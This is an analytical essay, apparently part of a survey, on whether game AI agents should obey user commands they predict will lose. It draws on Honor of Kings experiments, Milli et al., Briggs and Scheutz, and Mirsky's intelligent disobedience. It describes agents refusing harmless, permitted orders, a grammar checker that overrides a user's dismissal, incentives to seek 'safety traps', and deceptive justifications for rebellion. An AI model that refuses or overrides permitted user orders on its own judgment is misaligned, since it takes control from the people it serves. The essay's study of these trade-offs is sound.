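Users sometimes give commands that will probably lose the game. If nobody can get hurt, there is a good case for the agent showing the user its forecast and then obeying, because the user may know something the agent doesn't, or may want something other than a win. In the most relevant experiment, on teams in Honor of Kings, agents that chose which commands to follow won more matches than agents that ignored commands. The experiment did not include agents that always obeyed.

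### Refusal and neglect can give the same score

If a user orders strategy B, the weaker one in the earlier example, a team that ignores its code and a team that refuses the order both play strategy A. The user can't tell from the win rate which is happening.

A system that refuses a command has compared two forecasts. It can show them to the user, record each refusal, and let the user change how large the gap must be before it refuses. An agent that neglects commands usually has to be retrained, for instance with a conditioning reward large enough that it gets more reward by obeying.

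A designer can check for neglect by switching refusal off. If the team then plays B, it was able to obey and had been refusing. If it still plays A, the refusal messages were misleading, because the team would not have played B anyway. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) cites a related argument by Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz that an agent must understand an instruction before it can disobey it. Genuine refusal therefore requires a policy that can follow orders and a separate part that decides whether to follow them.

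### How the Honor of Kings agents chose commands

Gao and colleagues built their system this way for Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map and the first to destroy the other's base wins. A player gives a command by dragging a signal onto a small map. The agents have 20 seconds to carry it out, because strong players complete about 80% of their own plans in that time.

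One of each agent's three networks learned by imitating games played by the top 1% of players, and proposes a command for the agent itself. Another was trained by reinforcement learning to carry out commands, earning the game's usual rewards plus α times its progress towards the commanded place. With α at 16, the agent completed 82% of its commands and won about half its matches against the best earlier agents. Raising α further brought completion close to 100%, but the win rate fell sharply. Gao and colleagues explain that the commands were not always good and could get the agent killed.

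The third network, the selector, decides which command to follow. Every 20 seconds, it estimates how much game reward the agent would earn from its own proposed command and from each command it has received, then picks the command with the highest estimate. Rewards earned after reaching the destination count double, because going to the dragon is pointless if there is no time to kill it. The estimate is not a probability of winning, since the game reward includes gold, kills and damage to towers as well as victory. The agent gets no reward for pleasing the player who gave the command.

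Even when the selector accepts a player's command, the agent still chooses what to do at the commanded place, so a player who signals "kill the dragon" may get a teammate who goes to the dragon and then fights an enemy hero. The researchers chose this design because writing a separate reward for every possible action would have been impractical. Their results therefore show whether agents go where they are told, but provide much less evidence about whether they carry out the whole order.

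### The test with 30 players

The researchers tested the system with 15 players from the top 1% and 15 weaker ones from the top 30%. The players teamed up with three kinds of agent without being told which kind they had. The first kind ignored players' commands and followed only its own, the second picked a command at random, and the third used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the first kind. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to make them closer to human speed, and let them exchange commands with people but not with one another.

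| Team | Agents that ignored commands | Agents that picked at random | Selective agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weaker player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One strong player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two strong players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three strong players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Teams with more people won less often, because the agents play better than even strong players. In every kind of team, selective agents won 10 to 14 percentage points more often than agents that ignored commands. If each player's 20 matches with four agents were divided evenly among the three kinds, each figure in the first two rows comes from about 100 matches. The gap between 54% and 42% would then be about 1.7 standard errors. That gap alone could be chance, but four similar gaps in the same direction are fairly convincing.

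The selective agents followed 73% of strong players' commands and 61% of weaker players' commands. Strong players followed 75% of one another's. Gao and colleagues take the similarity between 73% and 75% as a sign that the selector evaluates commands much as strong players do, but the two groups could follow different commands at similar rates. If both were given the same set, they might both follow as few as 48% of the commands. There is better evidence from a scene with three competing commands, in which the selector's choices matched the strong players' rankings, but this is only one scene.

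An agent that passed over a command was not always refusing it. The system sends each command to all the agents, and four heroes may be too many for a job that needs two. In the scene with three commands, the selector sent two heroes to one place, two to another and one to the third. A player would probably call this sensible teamwork. But the published protocol has no message for declining a command, so the player has to work out from the agents' movements whether they declined it, divided up the work or did not respond.

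### Why random choice is not plain obedience

The random agents' low win rates don't show that obeying players makes agents lose. An obedient agent would follow the player every time, but an agent that picks at random can reject a good command in favour of its own worse one, and can drop a plan after 20 seconds because the next random pick is different. Four such agents may also scatter when the player wants them together. The study doesn't report how often the random agents followed players' commands, so it isn't clear how obedient they were.

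In a test without people, the way agents chose among commands made a large difference to how often they won. Teams of five agents sent one another commands and played 600 matches against WuKong, the earlier agent on which the system was based. Selective agents won 57.8% of matches, agents that ignored their teammates' commands won 49.2%, agents that always took the nearest command won 39.5%, and agents that chose at random won 18.5%. The nearest-command agents did 21 points better than the random ones, although they didn't judge whether a command was any good.

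The results for high values of α are closer to a test of plain obedience, because those agents completed almost every command and lost many more matches. But the commands came from the network that imitates strong players. Human commands might be better if the person has a plan for the whole match, or worse if the person is a beginner.

### When the agent's forecast leaves something out

Suppose an agent predicts that the commanded plan will win 35% of the time and its own plan 50%. The user may have seen something that the agent has not, such as an opponent who always falls for this trick, that raises the commanded plan's chance to 70%. If q is the probability that the user knows such a thing, obeying wins more often when

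0.35(1 − q) + 0.70q > 0.50, which means q > 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43.

The agent should therefore obey if there is more than about a 43% chance that the user knows something of this kind. The threshold is lower if the user's information also counts against the agent's own plan. For example, if that plan would win only 40% of the time against this opponent, the threshold drops to one third.

The calculation depends on where the 35% comes from. Most of the systems discussed here draw codes at random in training, without regard to the opponent. A forecast learned this way reflects how the plan does when it is chosen at random, so it is probably too low when a well-informed coach orders the plan. If the forecast instead comes from matches in which this coach gave the orders, the 35% already reflects the coach's knowledge, and raising it would count the same information twice.

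An agent can estimate the value of a user's orders from past results. If it has obeyed 100 orders that it predicted would lose, and the team won 60 of those matches, the orders did better than the agent's own plan, which wins 50% of the time. The standard error with 100 matches is about 5 points, so 52 wins would not show which was better. An agent that always refuses such orders never collects this evidence, so its forecast can stay wrong indefinitely.

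### The case for disobeying

People also give bad orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that a robot with a correct model of a fallible person can do better than one that always obeys. In their model, the robot and the person have the same reward, which is a weighted sum of features of each action. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the person's orders.

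The person gives order a with a probability proportional to

exp( Q(a) / β )

where Q(a) is the value of the action and β measures how error-prone the person is. If there are two possible orders, worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 0.5 gives the better one 88% of the time, and a person with β = 2 gives it 62% of the time.

After each order, the robot updates its estimate of the weights and takes whichever action is best under that estimate. It never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, because obeying is one of its options. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best. If the person makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn the weights.

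The proof assumes that each decision has no effect on the next, which isn't true in a football match, where one mistaken refusal can leave the whole team out of position. It also assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with wrong models in a game with ten actions and ten features that matter to the person. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out features that matter, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys.

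An agent that judges orders only by the chance of winning has this fault if its user cares about anything else. Suppose a coach values practice at defending as much as 20 percentage points of win probability. The commanded plan, with a 35% chance of winning, is then worth 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 to the coach, while the agent's own plan, with a 50% chance, is worth 0.50. An agent that compares only the chances of winning refuses the order every time, and it cannot represent what the coach wants however many orders it receives.

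Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and tests whether its model could explain each order taken alone. If it often can't, the robot goes on obeying. Suppose three strategies win 50%, 35% and 20% of games, and the coach orders the middle one for practice. If winning is the only feature in the model, no weight on winning makes the middle strategy the best choice, so the check detects that a feature is missing. But the check can miss the problem if the coach orders the weakest strategy, because a negative weight on winning would explain that order, as if the coach wanted to lose.

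In the simulation, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for strategy codes too, because a win rate is easy to forecast, while the model usually leaves out the user's other reasons for choosing a strategy.

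### When the user wants something other than a win

A player may order a spear attack because it is fun, or ask for a weak opening to learn how it fails. Either order can be right even if the agent correctly predicts that it will lose. There is little direct evidence from players on this. After each match in Honor of Kings, players rated their agent teammates from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect).

| Rating | Agents that ignored commands | Agents that picked at random | Selective agents |
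|---|---|---|---|
| Response to commands, weaker players | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Response to commands, strong players | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Overall, weaker players | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Overall, strong players | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Players thought the random agents responded to commands slightly better than the agents that ignored commands, but they liked the random agents much less overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters to players but is less necessary than winning. The selective agents scored highest on both counts even though they didn't follow more than a quarter of strong players' commands, so players don't seem to need an agent to obey every command.

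However, the researchers had told the players to win as often as possible, and paid them $5 per match and another $2 for a win, so the players had good reason to dislike a teammate who lost. Their ratings are little evidence of what someone playing for fun would want, and no evidence of what someone practising would want. This could soon matter, because the researchers plan to use these agents as teammates in the game's teaching mode, where a learner may want to try a losing plan and see why it loses.

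The simplest remedy is to ask the user what the match is for. If it is for practice, a low chance of winning is no reason to refuse the command. Sun and colleagues' football system already has something similar in its code, a weight on winning that the coach can turn down.

### Refusing in order to prevent harm

Most of the literature in favour of refusal is about orders that could hurt someone. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it:

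- The robot knows how to do it.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- The person's role obliges the robot to do it.
- Doing it breaks no ethical or social norm.

An order to play a losing strategy can meet all five conditions: the agent knows how to play it, is able to, has the time, takes orders from this user and harms nobody by obeying. On this account, the agent has no grounds to refuse just because it predicts a loss.

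Their demonstration also shows why an agent should give a reason when it refuses. A person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward off the edge of a surface. The robot refused and explained that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked. Because the robot had explained its refusal, the person knew what information it lacked and could supply it, much as a coach might tell an agent about an opponent's weakness. The system accepted the promise without checking it, so a false one would have led to a fall. This was a proof of concept with some hand-written explanations, and the paper reports no trials with users.

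Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, take guide dogs as their model. Trainers teach these dogs to disobey an unsafe command, or even to insist on another course. Mirsky sets out five steps a robot would need: keep a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interpret the immediate order, infer the plan behind it, check the plan against both goals, and mediate if they conflict. Mediation can mean suggesting another plan, asking a question or, as a last resort, overriding the person. Inferring the plan would also help when the agent predicts that an order will lose. "Park the bus" with ten minutes left makes sense if the coach wants to protect a draw, even though it lowers the chance of a win.

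Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, turn the guide-dog case into a game. A leader proposes actions, and a follower, who can see which ones are harmful, obeys or blocks them. The follower earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Its best strategy is to obey every harmless proposal, and they argue that the leader will then reach the goal if a safe route exists. But the follower can earn more in what they call a safety trap, a set of states where it can block harmful proposals forever while the leader makes no progress. A designer who rewarded a game agent for refusing bad orders might create a similar incentive to seek out situations where the orders are bad.

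The model also assumes that the follower always knows what is harmful. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real system could mistakenly obey a harmful order. A prediction that a command will lose is even less certain, because a plan with a 35% chance of winning often wins.

Others make a broader case for disobedience. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American) points out that people give confused instructions, fail to pay attention and sometimes try to deceive a machine. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) describes agents that can oppose their assigned goals or plans for reasons including safety, ethics, getting the task right and offering a different point of view. It also warns that an agent able to justify its rebellion could do so sincerely or deceptively. That possibility is a reason to record a game agent's forecasts before each match ends. If plans that it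 gives a 35% chance of winning succeed half the time when it obeys, its stated reason for refusing them is wrong, whether or not it is being deceptive.

### The case against letting machines refuse

Letting an agent refuse commands also takes control away from the user. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses a drone that has lost contact with its operator and detects women and children near its target. Refusing to attack would prevent a tragedy. But governments defend military AI by saying that people remain in control, and a machine that can refuse orders weakens that defence. Avoiding a loss in a game is a much weaker reason to give up control than saving civilians.

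Mirsky supports intelligent disobedience but describes several risks. A refusal that goes against people's intuition can reduce their trust even if it turns out well. It can be unclear who is responsible when a refusal causes damage. Someone might exploit the ability to refuse by persuading a system to override its own safeguards. She recommends starting with settings where the agent and the person have the same goals, defining clearly when the agent may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with human designers.

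Her examples show that the boundary is hard to maintain. At the lowest level of autonomy that allows disobedience, she says the user decides whether to accept a correction. But her example for that level is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A lawyer who had chosen the wording on purpose would have no way to keep it.

### What each design does when the forecast is wrong

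The main designs differ most when the agent's forecast is wrong. As an illustration, suppose the agent again gives the commanded plan a 35% chance of winning and its own plan 50%, but the user has information that would put the commanded plan's true chance at 70%. Suppose also that, after a warning, users with such information insist on their order 90% of the time and users without it 40% of the time, and that waiting for confirmation lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points.

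| Design | Wins if the forecast is right | Wins if the plan's true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 35% | 70% |
| Obey after a warning | 44% | 68% |
| Ask for confirmation | 42% | 66% |
| Refuse if the predicted loss exceeds 10 points | 50% | 50% |
| Obey within safety limits | 35% | 70% |

With these numbers, warning the user gives the most wins if the chance that the user knows something is between 25% and 82%. Refusal is better below that range and plain obedience above it. The warning works because informed users insist more often than uninformed ones. If users ignore every warning, warning amounts to always obeying, and if they always give in, it amounts to refusing. Frequent warnings make users more likely to ignore them. Mirsky notes that interruptions can annoy people, and cites a study in which operators performed better when they could ask for information when they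 needed it than when a system gave them a fixed series of explanations. A small display of the forecast that the user can open at any time might therefore work better than repeated alerts.

Asking for confirmation is most useful when an order is hard to undo. If a StarCraft agent warns the user but starts spending minerals immediately, they may be gone before the user changes the order. In a fast game, though, waiting five seconds for an answer uses up a quarter of a command that lasts 20 seconds. The designer also has to decide what the agent does until the user answers. If it follows its own plan, it effectively refuses the order whenever the user is too busy to reply.

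A refusal limit should apply to the gap in predicted chance of winning between the commanded plan and the best alternative. A team that is three goals down may have no plan with even a 10% chance, so an agent that refused any plan below 35% would refuse every order. A limit on the gap is still sensitive to forecast errors. If the error in the predicted gap has a standard deviation of 10 points and the limit is 10 points, the agent would refuse 16% of orders that don't reduce the chance of winning and accept 31% of orders that reduce it by 15 points. A limit on each order also doesn't cap the total loss, since a 10-minute match has room for 30 commands of 20 seconds each. If designers use a limit, the user should be able to see it, change it and switch it off.

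In an ordinary game, obeying within safety limits gives the same results as always obeying, because losing isn't dangerous. The two differ when a robot arm is told to move while someone's hand is in the way. It makes sense to accept more false alarms with the robot arm than in a game, because a missed hazard could injure someone, while a false alarm only stops a harmless movement.

None of these designs helps when the forecast is too optimistic. If the agent predicts a 60% chance of winning under an order that actually wins 35% of the time, it has no reason to warn, ask or refuse. A user who has seen no warnings may trust a bad plan more than before.

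Obeying the user is also harder to justify when several people share a team. In a match with three players and two agents, one player's experiment can make the other two lose a game they wanted to win, and the agents can't obey everyone at once. Briggs and Scheutz handle a similar problem by letting only an administrator give certain orders. A game could let a captain decide, or let an agent follow a command it predicts will lose only if the other players agree.
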